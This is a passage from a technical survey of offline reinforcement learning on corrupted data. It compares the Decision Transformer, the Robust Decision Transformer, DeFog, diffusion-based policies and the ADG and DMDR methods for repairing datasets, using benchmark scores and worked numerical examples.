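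The TRACER team say they took their settings directly from RIQL, but only two of the 12 random-corruption settings match in the published tables. They then tuned the Huber threshold further on Hopper, using two seeds. With adversarial rewards, TRACER scored 82.2 at a threshold of 0.01 and 51.3 at a threshold of 1, a gap of 31 points that is far larger than the gap between TRACER and RIQL. For SAM, Xu and Chen set $\rho$ separately for each task and for random and adversarial corruption, with values from 0.1 to 1. UWMSG's tuning also relied on clean returns.

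A practitioner with only a corrupted log can't measure clean returns. Choosing the settings that best predict held-out records, as in supervised learning, is misleading because those records are corrupted too. Suppose the held-out targets for an action are again 0.9, 0.9 and 9. The non-robust estimate of 3.6 has a mean squared error of 14.6, the Huber estimate of 1.4 has 19.4, and the correct value of 0.9 has 21.9. Validation by squared error would rank the three in exactly the wrong order.

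The median absolute error would rank them correctly because it ignores the one bad target, but it works only where most of the nearby records are right. It also measures only how well $Q$ fits its targets, which depend on a $V$ that may be wrong.

Fixing the settings in advance is probably safest. For corruption in all four elements, Yang and colleagues found that five networks, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 1$ worked best or nearly best on Walker2d and Hopper. They also found that RIQL needed less tuning when its policy output a normal distribution over actions instead of a single action, although the single-action version could score higher at high corruption rates. It would be fairer to test these methods by choosing one group of settings on some tasks, then reporting the scores on other tasks and other kinds of corruption without further tuning.

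## Sequence models trained on corrupted trajectories

RIQL and TRACER reduce the influence of wrong TD targets. The Decision Transformer (DT) uses no TD targets, which probably helps explain why it did so well on small corrupted datasets without special protection. But it still learns from wrong records, and Xu and colleagues designed the Robust Decision Transformer (RDT) to limit the harm from these records.

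### Why a history can help

DT's training target is the recorded action, so a misread state in one record does not change the targets of others. In the earlier example of a misread next state, the error at B would not have changed A's target. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists bootstrapping among the sources of instability that sequence models avoid. DT's supervised loss can also average out random errors in the labels, as it does in behaviour cloning.

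DT's other advantage is that it takes earlier states as input. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) points out that DT therefore does not depend on the Markov assumption that the current state is all a policy needs. That assumption is reasonable for clean MuJoCo data, but a corrupted reading of the current state lacks information that earlier readings contain. Suppose a cart is at 2.00 m, moving forwards at 0.50 m/s, and its position a tenth of a second later is logged as 1.33 m. A policy can detect the error only if it has both readings.

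If 30% of the states are wrong and the errors are independent, a window of 20 steps contains 14 correct states on average, and the chance that most of the 20 are wrong is only 1.7%. But if a sensor that takes ten readings a second sticks for two seconds, it fills the whole window with the same wrong reading, and the history doesn't help.

The survey *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (2024) makes the related argument that the many states and actions in DT's input keep it close to the behaviour policy, and so away from unseen actions. Wrong readings would presumably do this less well.

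To test which features of DT matter under corruption, Xu and colleagues varied the number of transformer blocks and the sequence length, and trained a version without the return-to-go. More blocks raised the scores on both MuJoCo and Kitchen. A longer history helped on Kitchen, but the pattern differed on MuJoCo. The return-to-go mattered little on Kitchen and more on MuJoCo. They suggest that Kitchen's sparse rewards make the return-to-go uninformative.

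The redundant history therefore explains DT's results on Kitchen better than its results on MuJoCo, although DT also scored twice as high as RIQL on the small MuJoCo datasets with noisy states. Larger models may also do better on clean data, so the result for transformer blocks does not show that size specifically protects against corruption.

### Where errors still enter

In *Decision Transformer* (2021), Chen and colleagues warned that data from questionable sources could add "destructive biases". Wrong actions harm Decision Transformer (DT) most, because it is trained to predict the actions in the data. Each wrong action also becomes part of the model's input for later steps. Across Xu and colleagues' nine small datasets, DT's average score was 38.5 with random noise in the actions, 46.0 with noise in the states and 50.9 with noise in the rewards. Adversarial changes to the actions lowered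 the average to 22.1.

Reward errors enter through the return-to-go, which is undiscounted. A reward that is 20 too high at step 800 therefore raises the return-to-go by 20 at every earlier step of that trajectory, whereas TD learning shrinks an error by a factor of $\gamma$ with each step back. The history does little to reveal the error, because all the returns in a window contain nearly the same later errors.

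Even so, the standard random reward noise often preserves the ranking of trajectories. Suppose a Hopper robot earns 3 per step. If it stays upright for 1,000 steps, its true return is 3,000, and the recorded return averages about 2,100 with a standard deviation of 300. If it falls after 200 steps, its true return is 600, and the recorded return averages about 420 with a standard deviation of 140. The two trajectories are still easy to tell apart. The return-to-go is much less reliable near the end of an episode. With ten steps left, its true value is 30, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 30.

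Reversing the sign of 30% of the rewards shrinks the returns further, to about 40% of their true values, but adds much less variance. DT's average was slightly higher with this adversarial change (54.7) than with random reward noise. The shrinkage could still matter at run time, because a target return of 3,000 would exceed the returns normally recorded in the log, and the model would have to extrapolate.

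### How Robust Decision Transformer works

Xu and colleagues presented the Robust Decision Transformer (RDT) at ICLR 2025. It keeps the architecture of the Decision Transformer (DT) but predicts the reward at each step as well as the action, so the network doesn't learn only from action labels, which may be wrong. Adding only reward prediction to DT improved its scores with noisy states and actions, but lowered them with noisy rewards, because the reward labels were then wrong.

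RDT uses embedding dropout to make the network less sensitive to wrong inputs. DT converts each state, action and return-to-go into a vector, called an embedding, before processing it. During training, RDT sets a random 10% or 20% of the entries in each embedding to zero, so the network cannot depend heavily on any one of them.

Dropping raw inputs would lose more information than dropping parts of their embeddings. The return-to-go, for instance, is a single number, so dropping it removes it completely, but it is still represented if only a tenth of its embedding is dropped. On Walker2d data with noisy states, embedding dropout performed better than dropping raw state dimensions or entire states. A dropout rate of 50% or more could lower performance.

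RDT deals with wrong labels by giving less weight to records that the model predicts badly. If $\delta$ is the distance between the predicted action and the recorded one, the record's squared error gets the weight

$$w = e^{-\beta\delta^2}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, an error of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.96 and an error of 2 gets 0.02. Because training treats the weight as a constant, a record's effect on the prediction is proportional to $w\delta$, so the record with the larger error has only about a fifth of the effect of the other. Under the ordinary squared loss it would have ten times the effect, and under a Huber loss with a threshold of at most 0.2 the two effects would be equal. RDT weights its reward predictions in the same way, with a separate $\beta$.

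These weights depend on the model's current predictions, so they work only once the model predicts correct records fairly well. Early in training, its prediction errors are large on correct records too. With $\beta = 30$, the value Xu and colleagues used for Kitchen, a record with a prediction error of 0.5 gets a weight of about 0.0006 whether or not the record is correct.

Iterative correction goes further and changes the dataset. RDT tracks the mean and standard deviation of the prediction errors. Starting at epoch 50 of 100, it permanently replaces any action whose error is unusually large with the model's prediction. It can also correct rewards this way, and it then recalculates the returns-to-go.

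Xu and colleagues added this detection method to plain DT and measured what share of the actions it flagged were corrupt. Few were at the start of training, which is why RDT waits before correcting actions. By the 50th epoch, 80% to 90% were corrupt, and the rest were correct actions that the method would overwrite. This measure does not count the corrupt actions that the method missed.

### The threshold for correction

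The printed rule for detecting a corrupt action seems to apply the standard deviation twice. With mean error $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, Xu and colleagues compute

$$z = \frac{\delta-\mu}{\sigma}$$

and replace the action if $z > \zeta\sigma$, with $\zeta$ set to 5 or 6. Since $z$ already measures the error in standard deviations, one would expect the condition $z > \zeta$. The two agree only if $\sigma = 1$. Xu and colleagues repeat the printed condition in their slides, and the pseudocode in the paper's appendix mentions the z-score but gives no threshold.

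The printed rule may not be the misprint it appears to be, since the usual rule would correct hardly anything. Suppose the model predicts every correct action perfectly, and the 30% of actions that are wrong have errors spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then $\mu = 0.15$ and $\sigma = 0.28$, so the largest possible $z$ is about 3, and no action reaches a threshold of 5. Under the printed rule with $\zeta = 6$, the threshold is $z > 1.67$, which catches every error above 0.615, or 38% of the wrong actions. As RDT corrects those actions, $\sigma$ falls, so the rule can catch more.

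Xu and colleagues report that the corrected actions approached the original clean ones as training continued. The code therefore probably follows the printed rule or computes $\sigma$ another way. But the printed rule depends on the units of the reward. If reward errors were spread evenly between 0 and 30 instead, the rule would require $z > 50$ and detect nothing, unless the code rescales the rewards first. Anyone reusing these values of $\zeta$ should check the rule in the published code.

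### Results on corrupted data

RDT averaged 57.8 under random corruption, compared with 45.1 for DT. Under adversarial corruption it averaged 54.3 and DT averaged 41.7. These are the averages over the nine small datasets from MuJoCo, Kitchen and Adroit:

| Corrupted element | DT, random | RDT, random | DT, adversarial | RDT, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 46.0 | 53.6 | 48.4 | 56.0 |
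| Action | 38.5 | 56.3 | 22.1 | 45.3 |
| Reward | 50.9 | 63.5 | 54.7 | 61.5 |

RDT's largest gains came when the actions were corrupted, as one would expect of a method that mainly targets wrong labels. For example, DT scored 5.4 on Kitchen with adversarially changed actions, while RDT scored 34.0.

RDT had the highest score in 24 of the 27 random settings. CQL beat it on HalfCheetah with noisy states and noisy rewards, and RIQL beat it narrowly on one Kitchen dataset with noisy rewards. RDT had the highest score in 20 of the adversarial settings and tied with DT in one.

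With more data, RDT's advantage over TD learning depended on the type of corruption. On the full MuJoCo datasets, RDT averaged 53.3 to RIQL's 47.0, but it led only with noisy states (46.9 to 22.7). RIQL did better with noisy actions (57.8 to 54.0) and slightly better with noisy rewards (60.4 to 59.0), even though RIQL probably needed longer training.

RDT also did well outside the robot tasks. In simulated financial trading, it earned an average reward of 434, about 20% more than DT, although Xu and colleagues state the gain as 12% in their text. RDT takes about 5% longer to train than DT. It takes less than a third as long as RIQL, though RIQL trains for ten times as many epochs.

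Xu and colleagues also corrupted states, actions and rewards together, each at a rate of 30%. If they selected the steps to corrupt independently for each of the three, about a third of the steps contained no errors. RDT had the highest average score in every task group, and under adversarial corruption it scored roughly twice as high as DT and RIQL on Kitchen and Adroit.

An ablation study added RDT's components one at a time to a DT that also predicted rewards, using one dataset from each task group. Each component improved performance, and Gaussian weighting helped most, particularly when rewards were wrong, but no single component matched the full method. Removing any one component from RDT also lowered its performance.

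### Corrupted training data and perturbed observations

A policy trained on a corrupted log may also face faulty sensors when it runs. Xu and colleagues tested this combination by training on data with random noise in all three elements, then perturbing the observations in the simulator at scales of up to 0.5. One perturbation was random. For the other, Action Diff, they drew 50 perturbed states and gave the policy the one that would change an agent's action most.

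RDT scored highest and remained stable even at a perturbation scale of 0.5, whereas the scores of DT and RIQL fell considerably as the perturbations grew. RORL, which was designed for perturbed observations but originally trained on clean data, failed on these tasks. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the corrupted training data.

The other three methods trained on the same noisy states, so exposure to noise alone does not explain RDT's stability. Embedding dropout is a plausible cause, since it trains the network to handle incomplete inputs, but Xu and colleagues did not test its effect separately here.

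The Action Diff attack chooses perturbations by their effect on a separate IQL policy trained on clean data, not on RDT, the policy under test. An attacker who could query RDT directly would probably find more harmful perturbations. The experiment covers only Kitchen and Adroit, and Xu and colleagues leave MuJoCo to future work.

### Rare actions, wrong states and task-specific settings

Gaussian weighting treats a badly predicted action as probably wrong, but a rare correct action is also hard to predict. Suppose most logged carts accelerate at a certain point, but one brakes to avoid an obstacle, and the braking action is 1 unit from the model's prediction. With $\beta = 1$ its weight is 0.37, and with $\beta = 30$ it is practically zero. Iterative correction might then replace the braking with acceleration. The return-to-go could help the model distinguish the two actions if braking earned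 a higher return, but the model would have few examples to learn this from.

This problem did not show up in the average scores when Xu and colleagues also added Gaussian weighting to behaviour cloning. With noisy rewards but correct actions, the weighting raised behaviour cloning's average score from 38.9 to 40.1. On the Adroit ball-moving task, the score fell from 36.1 to 32.2, but this drop was smaller than the spread between seeds. The tasks were not chosen to include rare but essential actions, so they are not a conclusive test of the problem.

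RDT does not correct corrupted states, because performance fell when Xu and colleagues tried it. States are harder to predict than actions because predicting them requires predicting how the environment responds. They can also have many more dimensions; in Kitchen, states have 60 and actions have nine. RDT's performance also declined on Walker2d at high rates of state corruption. Generative models trained to repair whole trajectories are one possible remedy.

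The settings also depend on the task and on knowing which element is corrupt. For actions, $\beta$ is 1 on MuJoCo and 30 on Kitchen. On Adroit it is 10 when the actions are corrupt and 0.1 when the states or rewards are. In experiments with one corrupt element, RDT corrected only actions when the actions were corrupt and only rewards when the rewards were corrupt. Someone using a real log may not know which to correct. Xu and colleagues did not tune for each dataset separately, but their choices still raise the same problem of selecting settings without clean returns.

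### Combining parts of different trajectories

Bootstrapping spreads errors, but it also lets TD learning combine parts of different trajectories, a process called stitching. Suppose one logged cart goes from A through B and earns nothing, while another goes from C through B and earns 10 at the dock. TD learning gives B a high value because of the second trajectory and passes that value back to A. DT's training data has no trajectory that starts at A and earns 10, so conditioning it on that return may not produce the right actions.

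*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) reports that these methods cannot stitch in general, even with infinite data. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) reports that later variants have shown some ability to stitch. Xu and colleagues' Adroit tests hardly require stitching because they use expert data, so DT's large lead there may not carry over to logs in which no single trajectory is good enough to copy.

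Return conditioning can also lead a model to imitate actions that earned high returns by luck. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* shows that return conditioning can recover the best policy in a deterministic environment but can perform much worse than that policy in one that is only slightly random. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) describes the same failure in random environments. Wrong rewards cause a similar problem even in deterministic environments, because a poor trajectory can have a high recorded return by chance. *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* addresses the case where a high return is due to a weak opponent.

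Results on clean data are consistent with this weakness. *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) found DT better than CQL and behaviour cloning with sparse rewards or low-quality data, but CQL did best when low-quality data came from a highly random environment. It also found that DT needed more data than CQL to learn a competitive policy, whereas CQL usually failed in Xu and colleagues' tests on small corrupted datasets. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) notes that the 2023 comparison used only the plain versions of behaviour cloning and CQL.

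### Missing frames

Some faults remove readings instead of changing them. *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) introduces DeFog, a version of DT for robots that lose contact with their controller. During training, DeFog hides randomly chosen frames and repeats the last available state and return-to-go in their place. It also adds a drop-span embedding, which gives the network the age of that information in steps. It leaves the recorded actions unchanged.

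After the main training, DeFog fine-tunes only the drop-span encoder and the action predictor, usually with at least as many frames hidden as before. Fine-tuning takes a fifth as many steps and never lowered performance on the MuJoCo datasets.

On the Walker2d expert data, DeFog's performance barely dropped with 80% of the frames missing at test time, while ordinary DT scored close to zero once more than 67% were missing. Training with hidden frames did not reduce DeFog's performance when every frame arrived. In one demonstration, a HalfCheetah agent kept running smoothly for more than 24 frames after receiving only the first observation. Hiding frames during training was not enough by itself, however. When Hu and colleagues trained TD3+BC with half the frames hidden, it improved slightly on Walker2d and Hopper but collapsed on HalfCheetah.

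*OnDeFog* notes that DeFog assumes a complete offline dataset and removes frames from it artificially. DeFog's main results therefore concern robustness at test time. A log with frames already missing could probably use the same input format if its gaps are marked. DeFog has no marker for wrong readings that look normal, and Hu and colleagues leave inaccurate observations to future work.

DeFog did worse than plain DT in Xu and colleagues' tests, averaging 38.1 to DT's 45.1 under random corruption. This may be because DeFog hides frames, which removes correct readings that would help the model detect the wrong ones. Hu and colleagues hid 80% of the frames for the medium-replay datasets. At that rate, a 20-step window has about four fresh states, and with 30% corruption only about three of those are correct.

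DeFog also drops each frame independently, so long gaps are rare in training. At a drop rate of 80%, about 17% of frames follow a gap of at least eight steps, but only about one in 70,000 follows a gap of at least 50 steps, which a network outage could easily cause.

*OnDeFog* adds online training to DeFog. It did as well as or better than DeFog on the Hopper and Walker2d medium-replay data, but worse on HalfCheetah, and it generally did slightly worse on the medium data. It assumes that no frames go missing during online training.

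### Diffusion policies and unreliable actions

A diffusion policy produces actions by removing noise. Training adds random noise to recorded action sequences, and the network learns to recover the originals. *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (Wei, Pfaff and colleagues, 2026) uses this process to learn from poor demonstrations without copying all their faults.

If two sets of actions differ, adding enough noise to both makes them hard to tell apart. Let $p$ and $q$ be the distributions of good and poor actions, $D$ the largest distance between any two possible actions, and $p_t$ and $q_t$ the distributions after adding noise with standard deviation $\sigma_t$. Then

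$$d_{TV}(p_t,q_t) \le d_{TV}(p,q)\,\frac{D}{2\sigma_t},$$

where $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. If $D = 2$ and $\sigma_t = 10$, the distance falls to at most a tenth of its original value. Wei and colleagues therefore use the poor data only at high noise levels, where the network learns the overall plan, and the good data at every level. They can also use poor data at very low noise levels if its small movements are sound but its overall plan is wrong.

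Wei and colleagues trained policies to move a simulated point through a maze, using 50 smooth trajectories and 5,000 jittery ones. A policy trained only on the smooth trajectories succeeded in 57.5% of attempts. Mixing the two sets in the usual way raised this to 99.4% but made the movements about twice as jerky. Their own method succeeded in 99.5% of attempts, with movements as smooth as those of the policy trained only on smooth trajectories. With a simulated robot arm, the three approaches succeeded in 46.0%, 59.9% and 65.9% of attempts, respectively.

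The jittery trajectories are accurate records of inefficient movement, so these results do not directly measure robustness to corruption. The method might well handle the standard random action noise, which also varies from step to step. A constant offset in a motor reading would be harder, because the added noise hides rapid variations before slow ones. The method does not yet handle shifts in the observations, and it requires knowing which data are good, although the good data made up only 1% of the total in the maze.

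*EgoForesight* (2026) applies a similar idea to videos of people's hands, from which software cannot estimate actions reliably. It gradually adds more noise to less reliable action labels while keeping the accompanying video clearer. It does not use the unreliable actions separately at low noise levels, because fine human hand movements may not suit a robot's hand.

Diffusion models can also repair demonstrations before ordinary training, as in *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025). In a simulated picking task with normally distributed noise, the method succeeded in 91% of attempts, compared with 44% for behaviour cloning on the noisy data. With uniform noise, which the standard corruption protocol uses, it succeeded in 72%, compared with 75% for behaviour cloning.

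## Detecting and repairing corrupted records

Most of the defences described so far leave corrupted records in the dataset and limit their effect during training, although RDT overwrites some actions and rewards as it trains. Cleaning the dataset before training lets any method learn from it. This requires a way to find the corrupted records and a choice between deleting and repairing them.

### What deletion costs

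Liu and colleagues tested deletion under ideal conditions. They added the standard random noise to 30% of the states in the three MuJoCo medium-replay datasets, then removed exactly the records they had corrupted. They trained CQL, IQL, RIQL, DT and RDT on clean, corrupted, filtered and repaired data, using 100% and 10% of each dataset.

Even with perfect filtering, the methods fell short of the scores they reached on clean data, especially on the small datasets. The sequence models, DT and RDT, failed on the filtered data. Repair did about as well as perfect filtering for CQL, IQL and RIQL, and much better for DT and RDT.

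Deletion hurts TD methods because it removes so much data. Deleting 30% of the states leaves only 49% of the transitions. Much of the removed data is correct, since the action and reward at a deleted step were never altered.

Sequence models are affected more because they need consecutive steps. If 30% of steps are missing at random, only $0.7^{20}$, or 0.08%, of 20-step windows are complete, and the unbroken stretches average 3.3 steps. Joining the stretches creates new errors. For example, if a cart's positions are 2.05, 2.11 and 2.17 m and the middle one is deleted, the cart appears to move 0.12 m in one step. Returns-to-go computed from the remaining rewards would also be about 30% too low. Marking the gaps, as DeFog does, might avoid some of these errors, but Liu and colleagues did not try it.

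### How ADG detects errors

Ambient diffusion-guided dataset recovery (ADG), which Liu and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, uses diffusion models for both detection and repair. Like a diffusion policy, these models learn to remove noise added during training. At noise level $k$, a sample $x^0$ mixed with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ becomes

$$x^k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,x^0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\epsilon.$$

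Here $\bar\alpha_k$ falls from nearly 1 at the lowest level to nearly 0 at the highest. The network $\epsilon_\theta(x^k,k)$ predicts the noise to remove.

A diffusion model trained this way on a corrupted log would learn the errors along with everything else. ADG therefore trains its detector only above a chosen level $k_a$, where the added noise hides most of the difference between clean and corrupted samples. Suppose the recorded errors are Gaussian with standard deviation $\iota$. After mixing, the noise variance is $1-\bar\alpha_k$ in a clean sample and $1-\bar\alpha_k+\iota^2\bar\alpha_k$ in a corrupted one. The ratio of the two is

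$$f_k = 1 + \frac{\iota^2\,\bar\alpha_k}{1-\bar\alpha_k}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is then $\tfrac12(\log f_k + 1/f_k - 1)$ for each number in the sample. With $\iota = 0.58$, the divergence is 0.32 at $\bar\alpha_k = 0.9$ but only 0.0003 at $\bar\alpha_k = 0.1$.

During training, ADG noises each window of the log to level $k_a$, adds more noise to reach a higher level $k$, and asks the network to recover the version at $k_a$. It computes that estimate from the predicted noise:

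$$\hat x^{k_a} = \sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{k_a}}{\bar\alpha_k}}\;x^k - \frac{\bar\alpha_{k_a}-\bar\alpha_k}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{k_a}\bar\alpha_k(1-\bar\alpha_k)}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x^k,k).$$

The network is thus never trained to reproduce the recorded values exactly, errors included.

To check a step, ADG takes the 11-step window centred on it, multiplies the window by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{k_a}}$ without adding noise, and uses the network to predict the noise in the result. The prediction should be close to zero for correct data and larger for a recorded error, which should resemble leftover noise. ADG scores the step by squaring and summing the prediction at the middle of the window. It then rescales the scores across the dataset to between 0 and 1 and flags every step above 0.2.

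The best choice of $k_a$ is a compromise. If the network's own prediction error has variance $\sigma^2$, the extra score of a corrupted record relative to a clean one's is

$$\frac{\iota^2\,\bar\alpha_{k_a}}{(1-\bar\alpha_{k_a})\,\sigma^2}.$$

The numerator divided by the first factor in the denominator equals $f_{k_a}-1$. Training is safe when this quantity is small, but corrupted records are then harder to detect. Liu and colleagues compared levels 15, 30 and 50 out of 100 on one Kitchen and one Adroit dataset. At level 30, the detector missed the fewest corrupted records, and nearly all the records it labeled clean were clean.

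### How ADG repairs them

A second diffusion model trains on whole windows, but its loss ignores the flagged steps. ADG then uses this model to remove noise from each flagged window and replaces only the middle step. Repairing that step's state can fix two transitions, because the state ends one transition and begins the next.

Most of the evidence for detecting and repairing a corrupted record comes from neighbouring steps. When Liu and colleagues reduced the window to a single step, detection, repair and IQL's score all became much worse. Windows of 7, 11 and 15 steps gave similar results. DT's scores depended less on the window size, probably because DT already compares a state with earlier ones.

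On HalfCheetah and Hopper, using one network for both jobs also worked considerably less well than using two separate networks, though it improved four of six results.

Liu and colleagues do not compare ADG with ordinary smoothing, which might handle much of this noise. Suppose the cart's position is recorded as 2.05, 2.63 and 2.17 m on three consecutive steps. Averaging the first and third gives 2.11 m, the correct value for the middle step. Fast-moving legs would be harder to interpolate, but without this comparison it is unclear how much of the gain requires a diffusion model.

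### What repair gained

The table shows scores before and after repair, averaged over 12 datasets: MuJoCo at 100% and 10%, Kitchen, and 1% of Adroit. "All" means the state, action and reward are corrupted at the same steps.

| Method | Random, states | Random, all | Adversarial, states | Adversarial, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 10.6 → 15.4 | 0.9 → 10.2 | 12.2 → 14.0 | 0.8 → 9.5 |
| IQL | 24.9 → 37.4 | 19.0 → 34.0 | 32.2 → 37.9 | 33.6 → 42.0 |
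| RIQL | 24.7 → 40.2 | 22.9 → 37.0 | 31.1 → 39.4 | 27.5 → 39.4 |
| DT | 45.0 → 58.3 | 32.7 → 41.0 | 46.2 → 60.4 | 47.8 → 54.1 |
| RDT | 51.9 → 57.8 | 51.8 → 55.7 | 51.3 → 57.6 | 41.7 → 49.3 |

Repair raised every average score. When states were corrupted, scores after repair were about the same for random and adversarial noise. IQL gained less from repair under adversarial noise than under random noise, mainly because adversarial noise had lowered its score less.

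Some individual results got worse. With random corruption of all elements, RDT's score fell from 58.6 to 51.2 on the full Hopper data, and with adversarially corrupted states it fell from 116.6 to 93.4 on the Adroit hammer task.

Liu and colleagues write that, under random corruption, IQL and DT with repaired data beat RIQL and RDT with unrepaired data in nearly all scenarios, but this does not hold for DT when all the elements are corrupt. In that setting, DT with repaired data did worse than RDT with unrepaired data on nine of the 12 datasets, and on Adroit it averaged 43.5 compared with RDT's 87.3. RDT's protections against wrong action labels evidently helped more than ADG's repairs on those tasks, and combining the two gave the best average.

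They also describe the repaired scores as close to the clean ones. This seems fair for DT. On the full MuJoCo data with noisy states, its average after repair was only four points below the clean average that Kostrikov and colleagues report, while IQL's was 28 points below. The comparison is rough because the clean scores come from a different team's runs, but the gap for IQL is large.

Corrupting all three elements at the same steps may also make the errors easier to find. If a task's true rewards lie between 0 and 5, a random number between −30 and 30 falls outside that range 92% of the time, so a range check would find most of the corrupted steps. The adversarial version reverses the sign of the reward, so in a task whose rewards are always positive, every corrupted step would have a negative reward. If the elements were corrupted at different steps, as in Yang and colleagues' mixed corruption,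 the detector would have fewer signs of corruption per step and fewer intact neighbours to compare with.

In another test, Liu and colleagues set 30% of the actions to zero. The average MuJoCo score was 8.3 on the damaged data, 36.5 after repair and 60.2 on clean data, so repair recovered about half of the loss.

ADG took 0.78 hours on one graphics processor for the full Walker2d data: 0.37 to train the detector, 0.22 to train the repair model and 0.19 to repair the data. Liu and colleagues point out that this is less time than any of the policy-learning methods takes. But it is added to the policy-learning time, increasing IQL's 3.90 hours by about 20% and DT's 1.22 hours by about 64%.

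### Errors outside the theory

The proofs assume that the errors are Gaussian, bounded in scale and independent. For any such noise, Liu and colleagues show that some level $k_a$ brings the clean and corrupted distributions as close as one likes. They assume without proof that training succeeds once the distributions are close enough, and they don't say how close that is. The formula for the detector's score also assumes that the network predicts accurately on windows without added noise, though it is trained only on windows with added noise.

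ADG works without Gaussian noise, and its assumption that the noise is Gaussian seems to matter little. On MuJoCo data with noisy states, repair raised DT's average by 14.2 points under the standard uniform noise and by 8.4 under Gaussian noise. For IQL, the gains were 10.3 and 9.2. The Gaussian noise was also larger, with a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.58, so these figures do not show that uniform noise is easier to repair.

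Whether the corruption is independent across steps probably matters much more. With 30% of steps corrupted at random, an 11-step window contains about eight correct ones. A stuck sensor can leave no correct reading in the window, which defeats ADG just as it defeats DT's use of history. If a sensor is biased by the same amount throughout the log, the biased readings are normal for that dataset, so the detector cannot identify them as errors.

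*Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* tests its repair method, DMDR, on simulated sensor drift in the picking task. The test adds a constant offset of 0.4 and Gaussian noise to a fifth of the samples. Behaviour cloning succeeded in 8.8% of attempts when trained on the noisy data and 76.4% after repair. The other four-fifths of the samples showed where the readings should have been. A sensor with a permanent bias provides no such reference, so the result does not show that DMDR could correct one.

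ADG's rescaling is another weak point. If the highest score sets the top of the scale, one extreme error can make ADG miss the others. Because scores are squared, an error ten times as large as the rest scores about 100 times as high. The rest are then rescaled to around 0.01 and treated as clean. Removing physically impossible values first would prevent this.

Users of ADG must also choose whether to give the diffusion models only the states or the states, actions and rewards together. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues based this choice on the known corruption. They used the same noise level, window and threshold for every task, so ADG needs less tuning than RIQL, but they checked the threshold of 0.2 on Walker2d against the clean data and the simulator scores.

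### Correct records that look wrong

A rare but real event can resemble an error. When a robot's foot hits the ground, its speed may change abruptly, and a model trained mostly on smooth motion may treat the change as noise. In the corridor example, the only reward in the log is the 10 for reaching the dock. If a detector flags it and a repair model replaces it with a typical reward, the log no longer shows that reaching the dock is rewarded. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ADG may have trouble with abrupt dynamics and sparse rewards.

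How much a detector's false positives matter depends on how much of the log is corrupt. Suppose a detector flags 95% of corrupted records and 5% of correct ones. If 30% of the log is corrupt, 11% of the flagged records are correct. If only 1% is corrupt, 84% of the flagged records are correct, so repairing them would mostly alter good data. Nearly all the benchmark results come from heavily corrupted logs, as in the first case.

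DMDR's filter is meant to avoid flagging rare actions, such as grasping an object, as corrupted. It first compresses each state or action with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input from a short summary. It then computes the local outlier factor, which compares the density of points around each summary with the density around its nearest neighbours. Fifty similar grasps therefore look normal even in a log of 10,000 records, because they are close to each other, but a single grasp would still look like an outlier.

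On the picking task, this combination led to 91.8% success, compared with 86.0% when DMDR used only the autoencoder's reconstruction error and 76.8% with only the local outlier factor. DMDR trains its repair models on the data these filters select, so a bad filter also damages the repairs.

DMDR always treats the most normal-looking half of the states and half of the actions as clean, and flags the rest. In the picking task only 20% of the states were corrupt, so at least 60% of the flagged states were correct. Another network estimates how much noise each flagged state or action contains, and DMDR leaves it unchanged if the estimate is low. DMDR deletes a record if its state and action are both flagged and neither can guide the repair of the other.

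The share to trust turned out to be critical:

| Share trusted | Records deleted, of 10,000 | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 107 | 53.8% |
| 70% | 993 | 84.6% |
| 50% | 2,638 | 90.5% |
| 40% | 3,760 | 32.6% |
| 30% | 4,993 | 3.0% |

The paper attributes the peak at 50% to the common assumption that at least half of any dataset is clean. But 80% of this data was clean, so that assumption does not explain why trusting 70% was worse than trusting 50%. The filter probably ranks records imperfectly, so a stricter cutoff helps by excluding more of the errors, until too little data remains. The best setting is right next to the steepest drop, so choosing it would be risky without a simulator to check the result.

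Repairing data badly can lead to worse performance than leaving it noisy. On a walking task, behaviour cloning earned a return of 4,457 on the noisy data and 5,066 after DMDR repaired it. The return fell to 4,261 when DMDR repaired every flagged item, including those that seemed to contain little noise. It was 2,703 when DMDR used the same noise estimate for every item, and 255 when a simpler regression method replaced the diffusion models. Several of these results varied by around 1,000 between seeds, so only the larger drops are clear.

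Liu and colleagues also compared repair with deletion. They deleted everything ADG's detector had flagged, then used their knowledge of the noise to remove any errors it had missed. IQL and RIQL still did better on the repaired data than on this "purified" version. However, the purified data also lacked every correct record that the detector had flagged by mistake, so it was a weaker baseline than a perfectly filtered dataset. Deleting only the flagged records did not consistently help, and a stricter threshold of 0.1 did no better.

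### Tracing a bad policy back to its data

A detector that looks only at the data can't tell whether an unusual record does any harm. Influence functions address this by estimating how a trained policy would change if one training example counted for slightly more. If $Q(\theta)$ is some measure of bad behaviour for network weights $\theta$, the influence of example $z$ is

$$I(z) = -\nabla Q(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta),$$

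where $\ell$ is the training loss for that example, $\hat\theta$ the trained weights and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. A positive value means that giving the example more weight would make the behaviour worse. The formula saves having to retrain the policy once for every example.

In *IF-CPS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) adapt this to controllers trained by behaviour cloning. They average three versions of the score. One measures violations of safety limits, another gives more weight to early steps, and the third accounts for how the machine's dynamics amplify an error. In six simulated tasks, they corrupted 5% to 20% of 100 demonstrations and tested whether the corrupted ones ranked highest.

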